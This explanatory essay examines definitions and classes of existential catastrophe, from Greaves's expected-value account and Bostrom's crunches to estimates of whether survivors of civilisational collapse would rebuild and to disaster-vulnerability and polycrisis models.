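Imaging also gives the intuitive result for the takeover, provided the description of the event includes the lock-in. Suppose the future is worth 100 before the takeover. If the event is described as a permanent dictatorship taking over, expected value drops to 0. If it is described only as a dictatorship taking over, and the evidence at the time supports a 10 per cent chance of permanence, expected value drops to 90 and the takeover doesn't qualify as an existential catastrophe.

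Greaves admits that the mistaken verdict on the discovery would probably do little harm. The public could make the discovery less likely by investigating less, but then they would also be less likely to learn that the regime was weak.

Imaging has its own problem with catastrophes that everyone already knows about. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and people have known this ever since, their expectations in 2023 already reflect it. Supposing in 2023 that the takeover happened doesn't change those expectations, so the takeover seems not to be an existential catastrophe. Greaves replies that we should judge the takeover by the evidence available before it happened. She adds that theories of scientific evidence face a similar puzzle about how a fact scientists already know can support a new theory, and she expects a solution to one to solve the other.

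The alternative is to use objective chances, which depend on how the world is rather than on what anyone knows about it. The objective chance of a good future collapses when the dictators take over and lock in their rule. The discovery doesn't reduce it further, so only the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also had objective probabilities in mind.

Greaves suggests taking these chances from everyday descriptions of the world. The chances of fundamental physics cannot be used, because if the basic laws are deterministic, the future that actually happens always had a chance of 1, and no event ever changes the expected value. In everyday descriptions, a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, and President Kennedy could put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. But descriptions from psychology,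 biology and the social sciences are at different levels and may give different chances for the same event. Greaves finds this complication unhelpful, so she prefers evidence and imaging.

### Potential

Most writers on existential risk define it in terms of humanity's potential, rather than value or expected value. Bostrom refers to the destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord describes losing potential as being locked into a bad set of futures. The lock-in may happen long before the worst effects. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* cites Ord's suggestion that climate change could be an example, because even if humanity survives this century, its actions now might make a later disaster almost certain.

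Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, not because he thinks only humans matter. He would extend "humanity" to any new moral agents that people create.

Greaves considers defining humanity's "potential" as the value of the best future that is still possible. Under this definition, a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown would leave that potential intact, because the best future could still happen. Extinction might leave it intact too, since, as Greaves notes, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom, however unlikely that is. Counting only realistic possibilities would bring in probability, since whether a possibility is realistic depends on its probability. Once probabilities matter, the natural measure is expected value. The dictatorship then correctly counts as destroying nearly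 all of humanity's potential.

Potential could also mean how well things would be expected to go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves rejects this reading because humanity acts badly in many of the scenarios that worry people. For example, if everyone in a permanent dictatorship followed the best possible course, the dictators would presumably give up power, so on this reading their rule would do little damage to humanity's potential.

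Greaves concludes that defining existential catastrophe by potential is equivalent to defining it by expected value, once "potential" is properly understood. The equivalence holds only for someone who shares her reasons for rejecting the other readings of "potential". Suppose a cultural change leaves people free and capable but permanently uninterested in using their abilities well. Greaves would call this an existential catastrophe because expected value falls sharply. In ordinary language, however, we might say that these people still have great potential and are wasting it.

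Bostrom's and Ord's definitions also require the loss to be permanent, which a definition based only on expected value doesn't guarantee. In one of Greaves's deliberately unrealistic cases, a sadist in this century creates an astronomical number of people and tortures them all. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, expected value falls by as much as it would if humanity went extinct, even though humanity goes on to have an excellent future. To exclude such cases, Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity.

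In one sense the loss from the torture is permanent, since the victims' suffering will always have happened. She has a stricter test in mind: at every later date, the future from then on must be much worse than it would have been. The torture fails this test because the people of 2200 can look forward to as good a future as if it had never happened.

### Existential eucatastrophe

If humanity escapes from the dictatorship, expected value rises by about as much as it fell at the takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event like this, which greatly increases expected value, an existential eucatastrophe, and the chance of one an existential hope. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life on Earth was probably an existential eucatastrophe. The emergence of multicellular life and of intelligence may have been others,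 to the extent that they were not inevitable.

The concept lets us describe the escape without retracting what we said about the takeover. Given what they knew, people were right to be willing to sacrifice almost anything to avoid the dictatorship, and they were then very lucky to escape it.

Preventing a catastrophe and promoting a eucatastrophe are often the same activity. Greaves shows this with an abstract model, which we can illustrate with invented numbers for space settlement, one of her examples of a possible future eucatastrophe. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity settles other planets, 10 if it survives but never settles them, and 0 if it goes extinct.

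| Probability of settlement | Expected value now | Change if settlement happens | Change if it never happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 | +85.5 | −4.5 |
| 50% | 55 | +45 | −45 |
| 95% | 95.5 | +4.5 | −85.5 |

When settlement has a 50 per cent chance, success would be a eucatastrophe and failure a catastrophe, so work that makes settlement more likely both increases existential hope and reduces existential risk. When settlement is already almost certain, success changes little and only failure would be a dramatic change. The reverse is true when settlement is very unlikely. The same failure can therefore be an existential catastrophe or a modest disappointment, depending on how good humanity's prospects were beforehand.

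The two ideas also differ because these words apply more naturally to things that happen than to things that don't. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement would be an event with a date, unlike never founding one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord similarly consider a planet where life could have arisen but didn't. They find it clearer to say it missed a eucatastrophe than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

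They also suggest that preparing the world to face whatever obstacles come increases existential hope. Greaves doubts this, because if the obstacles are further dangers, preparing for them is just a general way of reducing existential risk. She leaves open how many eucatastrophes people could realistically bring about.

### Value judgements in the definition

A definition that measures disasters against premature extinction will pick out terrible events only if premature extinction is itself terrible. Greaves assumes that it is, but acknowledges that this is controversial. The assumption fits with totalism, the view that an outcome's goodness depends on the total welfare of all the lives it contains. The implications of person-affecting views are less clear. Views that give much more weight to reducing suffering than to increasing happiness are less likely to support the assumption, and some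 people believe that humans harm other species so much that early human extinction would be an improvement.

The formula gives absurd results if humanity's future is expected to be worse than extinction. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, humanity's future has an expected value of −10, and α is one half. The threshold is then −5. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −5, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Extinction causes a loss of −10 (a gain of 10), so it doesn't count.

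Greaves thinks people who hold these views would still want the concept of existential catastrophe, because they would probably count a permanent totalitarian takeover as one. They would need a different benchmark, depending on why they think extinction is not very bad. Someone concerned about the harm humans do to animals could measure losses against the intrinsic value of human lives alone. Greaves doesn't work out benchmarks for the other views.

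Ord was once drawn to this objection himself. According to a review of *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books, as a younger man he sometimes took comfort in the idea that the destruction of humanity might not be bad at all. The reviewer thought Ord's case for caring about the distant future was incomplete. In a 2019 talk, Ord gave several reasons to prevent existential catastrophe that do not depend on the value of future lives. Such a catastrophe would harm everyone alive at the time and betray the earlier generations who built civilisation. Running the risk also shows a lack of patience, prudence and wisdom, and humanity may be the only intelligent life in the universe.

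People who want to avoid extinction for different reasons could disagree about which other disasters are existential. If only the welfare of people alive today matters, Parfit's first war, which kills 99 per cent of them, would destroy about 99 per cent of the value at stake. It would be an existential catastrophe even if the survivors rebuilt civilisation.

Bostrom accepts that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative. Whether humanity has died out is a factual question, but deciding whether an advanced civilisation has failed to use its abilities well requires a view about what is good. He imagines a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they would face the existential risk of choosing a future that seemed ideal but was deeply flawed.

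But he does not make badness part of the definition. He says an existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. A definition based on expected value would not count the milder catastrophe as existential, because the certainty of the worse one would already have lowered expected value and the milder one would raise it.

*Democratising Risk* treats the value judgements as a more serious problem. It argues that abstract and ambiguous definitions often hide moral and empirical assumptions that can distort how researchers prioritise risks and what policies they recommend. Its proposed remedies include deliberative democratic processes and studying extinction separately from its ethics.

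Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord also see possible advantages in a purely descriptive definition, partly because some scientific settings discourage evaluative language. She is not convinced that anyone should try to construct one. The only purely descriptive definition now in use is premature extinction, which leaves out too much. Researchers could instead use the evaluative concept to choose which events to study, such as a lock-in involving AI, and then analyse those events in more neutral terms. The moral assumptions that *Democratising Risk* aims to expose would still affect which events researchers chose.

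## Crunches, or survival without recovery or progress

In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes, using the "posthuman" stage of technological enhancement as his yardstick.

In a bang, a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life. In a crunch, human life continues in some form, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. In a shriek, humanity becomes posthuman but achieves only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom's example is an uploaded mind, copied from a brain into a computer, that improves its own intelligence until it can impose its preferences on everyone else. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation evolves gradually and irreversibly until the things people value have almost disappeared. For instance, a race to settle space might favour whoever spends every resource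 on sending out more probes.

Bangs, crunches and shrieks are classes of outcome, and one threat can lead to several of them. Nuclear war is second on Bostrom's list of bangs, but if some people survive it and never rebuild, the result is a crunch. A repressive world government causes a crunch if it takes over early and stops technology from developing. If it takes over a posthuman world and allows only a fraction of the good that world could contain, it causes a shriek.

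### What could cause a crunch

Bostrom names four possible causes of a crunch and adds a category for anything unforeseen.

Resource depletion does harm in combination with another disaster. A war or plague first destroys people's technology. The survivors then find that their ancestors have already extracted the coal, oil and minerals that were easiest to reach. Bostrom adds that good records of the lost technology would make rebuilding easier.

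A static social order could also stop progress. A religious or ecological movement might dominate the world and use advanced surveillance or mind control to defeat any revolt. Bostrom compares this to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. He doesn't think a world government would be needed to stop progress, since many places have stagnated or regressed for long periods, and many regions still struggle to build institutions that support growth.

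In what he calls technological arrest, nobody destroys or forbids anything. The remaining steps to a posthuman world are simply too difficult.

The last cause is "dysgenic" pressure, a term from eugenics. The worry is that an advanced society may need a large enough share of intellectually talented people, who may have fewer children than others. Bostrom discounts this worry, partly because IQ scores rose dramatically over the twentieth century, although he considers it unsettled whether the rise reflects real gains in important abilities. He also expects genetic engineering to give parents more control over their children's traits, and thinks natural evolution in humans is far too slow to matter before other developments overtake it.

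Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang. He gave no figures, but said the crunch scenarios would deserve a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially. The definition partly supports his ranking, because extinction only has to happen once, whereas the cause of a crunch has to hold humanity back for the rest of its history.

### The classes of 2013

When Bostrom replaced posthumanity with technological maturity in 2013, he also replaced the four classes. The table pairs each old class with the new one closest to it.

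| Class of 2002 | Closest class of 2013 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bang: intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly | Human extinction: humanity dies out before technological maturity | The new class includes slow extinction but excludes extinction after maturity |
| Crunch: human life continues but can never become posthuman | Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Maturity is a higher standard than an early form of posthumanity |
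| Shriek: humanity becomes posthuman in a very narrow way | Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in an irredeemably flawed way | A shriek does not require mature technology |
| Whimper: a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then ruins them | Ruination can be sudden |

Slow extinction shows how inexact the match is. Suppose civilisation collapses and the survivors farm for 20,000 years, dwindling until the last of them die. This is human extinction in the 2013 scheme, but it is neither a bang, which must be sudden, nor a crunch, in which human life continues. The 2002 paper mentions one slow route to extinction, a gradual loss of fertility. Bostrom leaves it off his list of bangs because it seems too unlikely, and he does not mention that it would not be sudden.

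Whimpers don't fit neatly into one class of the 2013 scheme either. Bostrom warned in 2002 that near-term choices could start an evolutionary process that nobody could later stop. If a civilisation is already doomed to decay in this way when it reaches maturity, the 2013 scheme treats it as a flawed realisation. Subsequent ruination applies to a civilisation that had good prospects and lost them. It would include a war that suddenly wiped out a flourishing mature civilisation, which the 2002 definitions classed as a bang.

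### Collapse, plateau and recurrence

The 2013 paper describes three forms of permanent stagnation. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it. In a plateau, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below technological maturity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and recovers in an endless cycle.

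Bostrom expected people to rebuild eventually even after a total collapse, so he thought anyone predicting a permanent collapse should explain what would prevent recovery. He considered a plateau a less imminent threat while technology was changing quickly, though a stable world regime could impose one.

Recurrent collapse needs an unusual cause, one strong enough to bring down civilisation everywhere but too weak to kill everyone. It must also recur each time people rebuild, however much their circumstances differ and whatever they have learned from earlier collapses. Bostrom argued that the longer the period considered, the more likely it is that the cycle ends.

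Suppose that each cycle brings a 10 per cent chance of leaving the pattern for good. The chance of still being in it after n cycles is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35 per cent after ten cycles and 0.5 per cent after fifty.

Humanity can leave the cycle by reaching maturity, by collapsing permanently or by dying out, so leaving it is not necessarily good. If 70 per cent of departures were extinctions, the chance of existential catastrophe would be at least 70 per cent, even though the cycle would almost never be permanent.

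The calculation also assumes that earlier collapses don't affect the chance of leaving the cycle. But each civilisation would burn coal that its successors might need, and would leave behind ruins and records that might help them. Suppose the first effect dominates, so that the chance of leaving starts at 10 per cent and halves after each collapse. Humanity then has an 81 per cent chance of never leaving, however many times it tries. Endless recurrence is therefore unlikely only if the chance of leaving falls slowly enough.

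The 10 per cent figure could also be wrong. Suppose we are 90 per cent confident in it but think there is a 10 per cent chance that something about human societies makes escape impossible. The chance of still being in the cycle after fifty collapses then rises from 0.5 per cent to about 10.5 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the case where escape is impossible, so people who dug up the remains of fifty earlier industrial civilisations should suspect that they cannot escape either.

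### Would survivors rebuild?

No collapse in history has killed more than 20 per cent of the world's population, according to a script from the video channel A Happier World. The script summarises the chapter on collapse in *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill. Among the script's examples, Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bombing, Europe's population took two centuries to recover from the Black Death, and the city of Rome did not exceed its ancient peak until the 1930s. Survivors of these disasters could draw on people and goods from places that had suffered less, which might not be possible after a global collapse.

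Luisa Rodriguez considered whether the survivors of increasingly deadly disasters would stay alive in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020). She judged extinction within about a generation fairly unlikely even if 99.99 per cent of people died, leaving 800,000. Her best guess was that extinction would become more likely than not once the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

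One of Rodriguez's main reasons is that survivors would be scattered, so a drought or epidemic that wiped out one group would spare others. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With eight groups of a million and the same 99 per cent chance for each, the chance of extinction is 92 per cent, but Rodriguez thinks 99 per cent is far too pessimistic for a group that large. She also points out that the calculation treats the groups' fates as independent. A long volcanic winter that ruined harvests everywhere would make extinction more likely than these figures suggest.

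*What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (Rodriguez, 2022) examines whether the descendants of people who survived a collapse would recover modern technology. Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it with a warning that parts were likely to be substantially wrong.

Rodriguez starts from a pessimistic case in which people have gone back to hunting and gathering. Farming began independently in several regions after the last glacial period ended, so she expects it to return within years if the climate is suitable. It is harder to estimate how long industry would take to return, because the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think the Roman Empire or Song China could have industrialised, while others think Britain had a rare combination of advantages. Her best guess for the average time from farming to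 industry is 10,000 years. Her pessimistic figure is 90,000 years, which assumes that only one in ten reruns of history would industrialise as early as ours did.

She then estimates how much the remains of the old civilisation would speed things up or slow them down.

| Factor | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge, mainly in books | 1.1 to 2 times |
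| Population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times as fast as the original development. Recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years on Rodriguez's best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years on her pessimistic one. Much of the acceleration comes from institutions, and she calls her view of their effect very speculative. Without the institutions row, recovery would be roughly 0.5 to 9 times as fast, so it could take longer than the original development did.

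The estimate for knowledge is more modest, although Rodriguez gives more evidence for it. People have lost important skills even when they still had examples to study. For centuries, builders had mostly forgotten how to make concrete, though Roman concrete buildings were still standing. She thinks books would make a large difference. Of the world's 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would be unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. But books are a poor substitute for practical skills such as a surgeon's, and a small population has fewer people to learn them from.

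Finally, Rodriguez compares the time needed for recovery with the time before a natural disaster might kill everyone. Her results match a simple formula:

chance of recovery = L / (L + T)

L is the average time until natural extinction and T is the average time until recovery. Her headline odds of recovery are between about 97 and 99.99 per cent, assuming that L is 870,000 years and T is between 100 and 30,000 years. If L is 14,000 years and T is 300,000 years, as long as our species took to industrialise the first time, the chance falls to 4.5 per cent. Both values of L are deliberately cautious because they come from upper limits on the rate of natural extinction.

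The formula assumes recovery could come early or late, with T only as the average time. This matters greatly in the worst case, where the 4.5 per cent comes from histories in which people recover much sooner than average. If recovery always took exactly 300,000 years, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in two billion.

More importantly, the formula excludes the possibility of a crunch. It assumes that survivors will always recover unless they die out first. When Rodriguez considers the end of the biosphere, perhaps a billion years away, as the only cause of extinction, her table gives a 100 per cent chance of recovery in every case. Her headline odds therefore describe the risk of slow extinction, assuming that no obstacle to recovery is permanent.

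### Climate and coal

When Rodriguez published the draft, she said she had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. Temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

MacAskill is less worried about climate change as a direct cause of collapse. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he argues that richer countries could adapt to the heat, that farming would suffer less in temperate regions than in the tropics, and that frozen land further north would become usable. Survivors of a collapse could still move to cooler places, but they would no longer have the wealth that some of this adaptation requires, so warming might still hold them back.

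Sources disagree more directly about fuel. A Happier World says that easily accessible coal is disappearing rapidly and that 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise without it, which it gives as another reason to close coal plants. MacAskill (2022) also refers readers to an essay by Lewis Dartnell, a researcher who has written a book on rebuilding civilisation. The essay concludes that reindustrialising without fossil fuels would be difficult.

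Rodriguez, who worked under Dartnell's supervision, thinks enough coal remains for a recovery. In 2018 the largest coal mine in the world, North Antelope Rochelle in the United States, produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. It is a surface mine, so survivors could work it without particularly advanced technology. They could also make charcoal from wood. Rodriguez is much less sure that resources would last through many collapses, and she acknowledges that her argument describes present conditions, which may change. Much of this disagreement therefore depends on when a collapse happens. There may be enough accessible coal for one recovery now, but too little after another century of mining.

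*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) uses more historical data and reaches a less confident conclusion. Archaeological evidence suggests that getting from hunting and gathering to settled farming takes about 2,000 years. Historical records from 23 regions suggest another 2,500 years from early farming to a complex pre-industrial society. Jehn allows 500 years for industrialisation, based on the falling share of workers in farming. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500.

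Jehn's figures apply only where conditions are favourable. They come from societies that did develop, so they indicate how long development takes but not how often it happens. Jehn doubts that farming is likely to develop again, because modern humans lived for nearly 200,000 years without it, though a stable climate might improve the odds. Rodriguez considers a stable climate the main requirement, so she expects farming to return quickly. Jehn thinks that people who were farming again would probably get back to pre-industrial levels, but considers anything beyond that quite uncertain. Past civilisations have used up the easily accessible coal and ore, but they have also left refined metal in their ruins that survivors could melt down.

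Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on collapse and recovery for the book *How Worlds Collapse*, summarised his conclusions in a comment on the script from A Happier World. He thinks that an unrecoverable collapse and a collapse leading to extinction are both unlikely, although nobody can rule them out. He is more concerned with which political and ethical systems would dominate the rebuilt world, since they could be much worse for future progress than today's. Estimates of how soon industry would return do not cover this. Rodriguez's calculation would count a cruel empire with factories as a recovery, but if that empire later reached technological maturity, the result might be a flawed realisation.

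### The contented society

Permanent stagnation can happen without a collapse or even much hardship. A billion people might live within the Earth's limits, treat one another fairly, have good medicine and enjoy their lives, while their technology never advances far beyond today's. Under the 2013 scheme, this society has plateaued, which counts as an existential catastrophe.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to this result in *Democratising Risk*. Their example is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition puts that future in the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war, which they expect many people to find counterintuitive. They trace the result to what they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism and total utilitarianism with strong longtermism, the view that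 people should sometimes choose the option with the best expected effect on the long-run future.

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold this combination of views. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. They accept that an unpopular view may still be correct, but are concerned that a field claiming to speak for all humanity relies so heavily on one.

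Bostrom's definition puts the contented society in the same category as a nuclear wasteland, but this doesn't imply that they are equally bad. A total utilitarian, however, might consider them almost equally bad. *Democratising Risk* cites estimates of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth and 10⁵⁸ happy simulated minds if it settles much of the universe. Suppose all these lives are equally good and their value adds up. A contented society of 10¹⁶ people would then achieve one part in 10⁴² of the possible value, and the loss would be almost exactly as great as if everyone had died today. Someone who accepts the same moral theory but thinks humanity was never going to leave Earth could see hardly any loss.

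Stagnation is also worrying for a reason that doesn't depend on simulated minds or enormous populations, which is that a society with too little technology remains exposed to natural disasters. If its chance of natural extinction were one in 870,000 a year, it would last 870,000 years on average, less than a thousandth of the billion years in Cremer and Kemp's example. The real risk may be much lower, but the society would still benefit from being able to deflect an asteroid. Bostrom thought in 2002 that people would have a good chance of doing this with a rocket and a nuclear bomb if they spotted the asteroid in time. This is a reason to keep roughly today's technology, which is far short of technological maturity.

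Bostrom's 2013 paper contains a possible reply based on option value, the benefit of being able to choose later. He argues that people may be deeply confused about what is ultimately valuable, so they should preserve, and if possible improve, their ability to recognise value and steer the future towards it. A capable and wise humanity could still choose a quiet life on Earth, but one that had lost the ability to develop would have no other choice, even if it later discovered that this life was a mistake.

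This is a good argument against closing off development permanently, but a weaker one for the claim that never reaching maturity is a catastrophe. Suppose the contented people keep their laboratories and universities open, reconsider their choice in every generation, and always decide against going further. They keep the option that Bostrom values but never use it. His class of permanent stagnation still includes them, because it covers any humanity that survives without reaching maturity. His general definition of existential catastrophe arguably does not, because it requires the destruction of humanity's potential. If a regime that nobody could remove had banned research instead, the option would be gone, and both the class and the general definition would apply.

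Pursuing maturity can also destroy options. Bostrom himself wrote in 2002 that the greatest existential risks over the next couple of centuries appear to come from the activities of advanced technological civilisations. A society unsure of its values might therefore have good reason to delay some technologies, provided it could later reverse the decision.

Cremer and Kemp also start from moral uncertainty, but conclude that more people should have a say in which risks humanity takes. Their conclusion is compatible with Bostrom's unless a majority votes to give up advanced technology for good. Even if everyone alive voted for that, Bostrom's argument would still be a reason not to make the decision irreversible.

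## Shocks, slow pressures and vulnerability

Either an afternoon of nuclear war or centuries of soil erosion could leave humanity in a crunch. Bostrom's term describes only the resulting state. To describe how the harm happens, people who study catastrophes use words such as shock, stress, trigger and vulnerability, many of which come from research on earthquakes, floods and famines.

"Shock" has no single agreed meaning in this literature. *Understanding polycrisis*, a review of research on interacting crises, uses speed to distinguish acute shocks, which seem to arise instantly, from long-term stresses, which take decades or more. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) discusses exogenous shocks, which come from outside a system and may be quite small. *At Risk* (Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, 2003), a book on natural hazards, uses the word for poor families' repeated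 losses of crops, livestock and homes. "Termination shock" is the rapid warming that would follow if people cooled the planet artificially and then stopped.

In most of these uses, a shock is a sudden damaging event, as opposed to a pressure that builds slowly. Either can kill everyone, cause a crunch, or do damage that people repair within a few years.

### The pressure-and-release model

Disaster practitioners use "crunch model" as another name for the pressure-and-release model in *At Risk*, which is unrelated to Bostrom's crunch. In this model, the crunch happens to people caught between a natural hazard and their own vulnerability. Reducing that vulnerability provides the release.

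Wisner and colleagues define vulnerability as the characteristics of a person or group, and of their situation, that affect how well they can anticipate, cope with, resist and recover from a hazard. They trace it back through three stages. Unsafe conditions are the immediate problem, such as a weak house on a steep slope. Dynamic pressures are the processes that produce those conditions, including rapid urban growth, war and foreign debt. These pressures stem from root causes in the way a society distributes power and resources.

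The same kind of process can be a root cause or a dynamic pressure, depending on when it happened. In 1521 the Spanish decided to build what became Mexico City on the bed of a lake they had drained. *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk* classes that decision as a root cause, but would class a city's recent growth as a dynamic pressure.

The earthquake that struck Guatemala in 1976 shows how the stages fit together. It killed about 23,000 people. The hazard was the shaking ground, but death rates were highest among slum dwellers in Guatemala City and Mayans in impoverished towns and hamlets. Middle-class families had safer homes and recovered more easily, and one journalist called the event a "class-quake". The poor lived in unsafe conditions because their houses were flimsier than those of the rich and stood on steeper slopes. Urban growth is a likely dynamic pressure, since people who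 need work in a city often settle on whatever nearby land they can afford, even if it might slide. The root causes include a long history of political violence and injustice, which left the poor with few means of protecting themselves.

People became more vulnerable in the years that followed. During a civil war that lasted until 1996, soldiers herded hundreds of thousands of Mayans into new settlements, and others fled to remote mountains or to camps in Mexico. Many ended up in places where another earthquake or landslide could harm them.

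Wisner and colleagues summarise their view in what they call a pseudo-equation:

R = H × V

In the formula R = H × V, R is the risk of disaster, H the hazard and V the vulnerability of the people it might strike. The formula can't be used to calculate risk, because hazard and vulnerability have no agreed units. The multiplication sign means that neither is enough alone. A violent earthquake in an empty desert is not a disaster, and a city of badly built houses won't have an earthquake disaster if the ground never shakes.

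Vulnerability explains some disasters much better than others. In 1986 a cloud of carbon dioxide rose from Lake Nyos in Cameroon and killed 1,700 people in nearby villages as they slept. Rich and poor died alike, and their only vulnerability was that they lived there. Wisner and colleagues place this event at the end of the range of disasters where natural causes matter most. They leave mass extinctions out of their analysis because these are beyond the scale of human systems, and nuclear war because people produce it directly.

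The model was not designed for existential risks. One of its main uses is to explain why a disaster kills some groups and spares others, and that question does not arise if everyone dies.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas adapt the approach by considering the weaknesses of humanity as a whole. They think researchers have concentrated too much on existential hazards, which are events that could destroy humanity's future by themselves. In a "boring apocalypse", slow, intertwined processes could also destroy that future without a spectacular cause.

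Liu and colleagues divide existential risk into three components. A hazard is an external source of danger. A vulnerability is a weakness in human social, political, economic or legal systems that makes people more likely to succumb to a hazard. Exposure is the contact between the two. In an earthquake, the hazard is the ground movement, the vulnerability is a building that would fall down, and the exposure is the building's location in an earthquake zone. They express risk as the product of the three components, again as a summary rather than a calculation.

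They distinguish four types of vulnerability according to how people come to have it.

| Type | Where it comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Human existence itself | Dependence on food, water and air |
| Passive | Failure to act | No system for deflecting asteroids; little investment in food that could be produced during a volcanic winter |
| Active | Careless or badly designed action | Reliance on a few staple crops that a single disease could destroy; centralised electricity grids that a solar flare could damage |
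| Intended | A decision to keep the weakness for a purpose | Nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false; software flaws that intelligence agencies keep secret so that they can exploit them |

Both passive and active vulnerabilities can be built, institutional or cultural. The lack of an asteroid defence is a built vulnerability, the lack of an effective global organisation for managing crises is an institutional one, and the public habit of laughing at disaster scenarios is a cultural one.

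Exposure has four parallel types: ontological, indirect, direct and intentional. Liu and colleagues illustrate intentional exposure with New Orleans, which lies between the Gulf of Mexico and a lake. After Hurricane Katrina flooded the city, the US government spent billions of dollars rebuilding it and gave residents incentives to return, although the site remained unsafe. People often accept danger for the sake of culture, history or income, and Liu and colleagues think governments do the same on a larger scale.

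The types help in choosing a response. A government can change its policy on launching missiles, but no law can end humanity's need for air. Liu and colleagues worry that officials will adopt a single technical fix, such as faster vaccine production, and conclude that the world is safe. They accept that for a few hazards, prevention is the only option. If a physics experiment could make the surrounding region of space uninhabitable, for example, better institutions would help only by preventing the experiment.

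The types are less useful for sorting dangers into separate categories. Liu and colleagues list supervolcanoes as a form of exposure, though most people would call them hazards. They also class nuclear weapons as an exposure, but the policy of launching them on warning as a vulnerability. Sorting is difficult partly because they define a hazard as external. An earthquake is clearly external to the society it strikes, but a world war arises from the same political systems that contain the vulnerabilities.

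Liu and colleagues claim that even a minor hazard could end in existential catastrophe if the vulnerability is great enough. They cite the historian Niall Ferguson, who compares civilisations to a sandcastle that one more grain of sand can bring down. Past collapses were regional, but Liu and colleagues argue that formerly separate civilisations have now merged into one, so the next collapse could be global. This history supports the possibility of a global collapse, but such a collapse would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered.

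### Slow stresses and fast triggers

The sandcastle's collapse requires both a slow build-up and a final grain. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) base their model in *Global polycrisis* on this combination. They define a global polycrisis as crises in several global systems, such as energy, food and finance, that affect one another in ways that significantly worsen humanity's prospects. They first explain how a crisis begins in a single system.

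In Lawrence and colleagues' model, slow-moving stresses combine with a fast-moving trigger to push a system out of equilibrium, and the instability harms a large number of people. Stresses develop over years or decades, and triggers over days or months. They picture the system as a ball in a basin. Small disturbances move the ball, but it rolls back towards the bottom. Stresses make the basin shallower, until a push that would once have been harmless knocks the ball out.

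The worked example is the global financial crisis of 2008–9. The stresses included growing trade in opaque financial products backed by overvalued housing, and large banks' dependence on one another because they held so many of the same products. The trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which started a series of defaults. The crisis ended when central banks rescued the major commercial banks, cut interest rates and put huge sums into their economies. The world economy then settled into a new equilibrium of weak demand, low growth and very low interest rates.

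Lawrence and colleagues treat a crisis as requiring both a stress and a trigger, but the two require different kinds of foresight. Stresses are often global and change fairly predictably, while most triggers are local and unpredictable. A regulator in 2006 could hardly have known which bank would fail first, but could have tried to measure how badly the failure of any large bank would damage the others.

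Sometimes the trigger is just the last increment of the stress. Gradual warming, for example, could tip part of the climate system into a new state without any outside event. This matters for the meaning of "shock", because the change may be sudden even though no sudden event caused it.

The model also distinguishes a crisis from a bad state of affairs. A crisis ends when the system settles into an equilibrium, even a terrible one. Lawrence and colleagues point out that slavery and imperialism caused immense suffering over long periods because they were stable. Similarly, the collapse that led to a permanent crunch would be a crisis, but the thousands of years afterwards would not.

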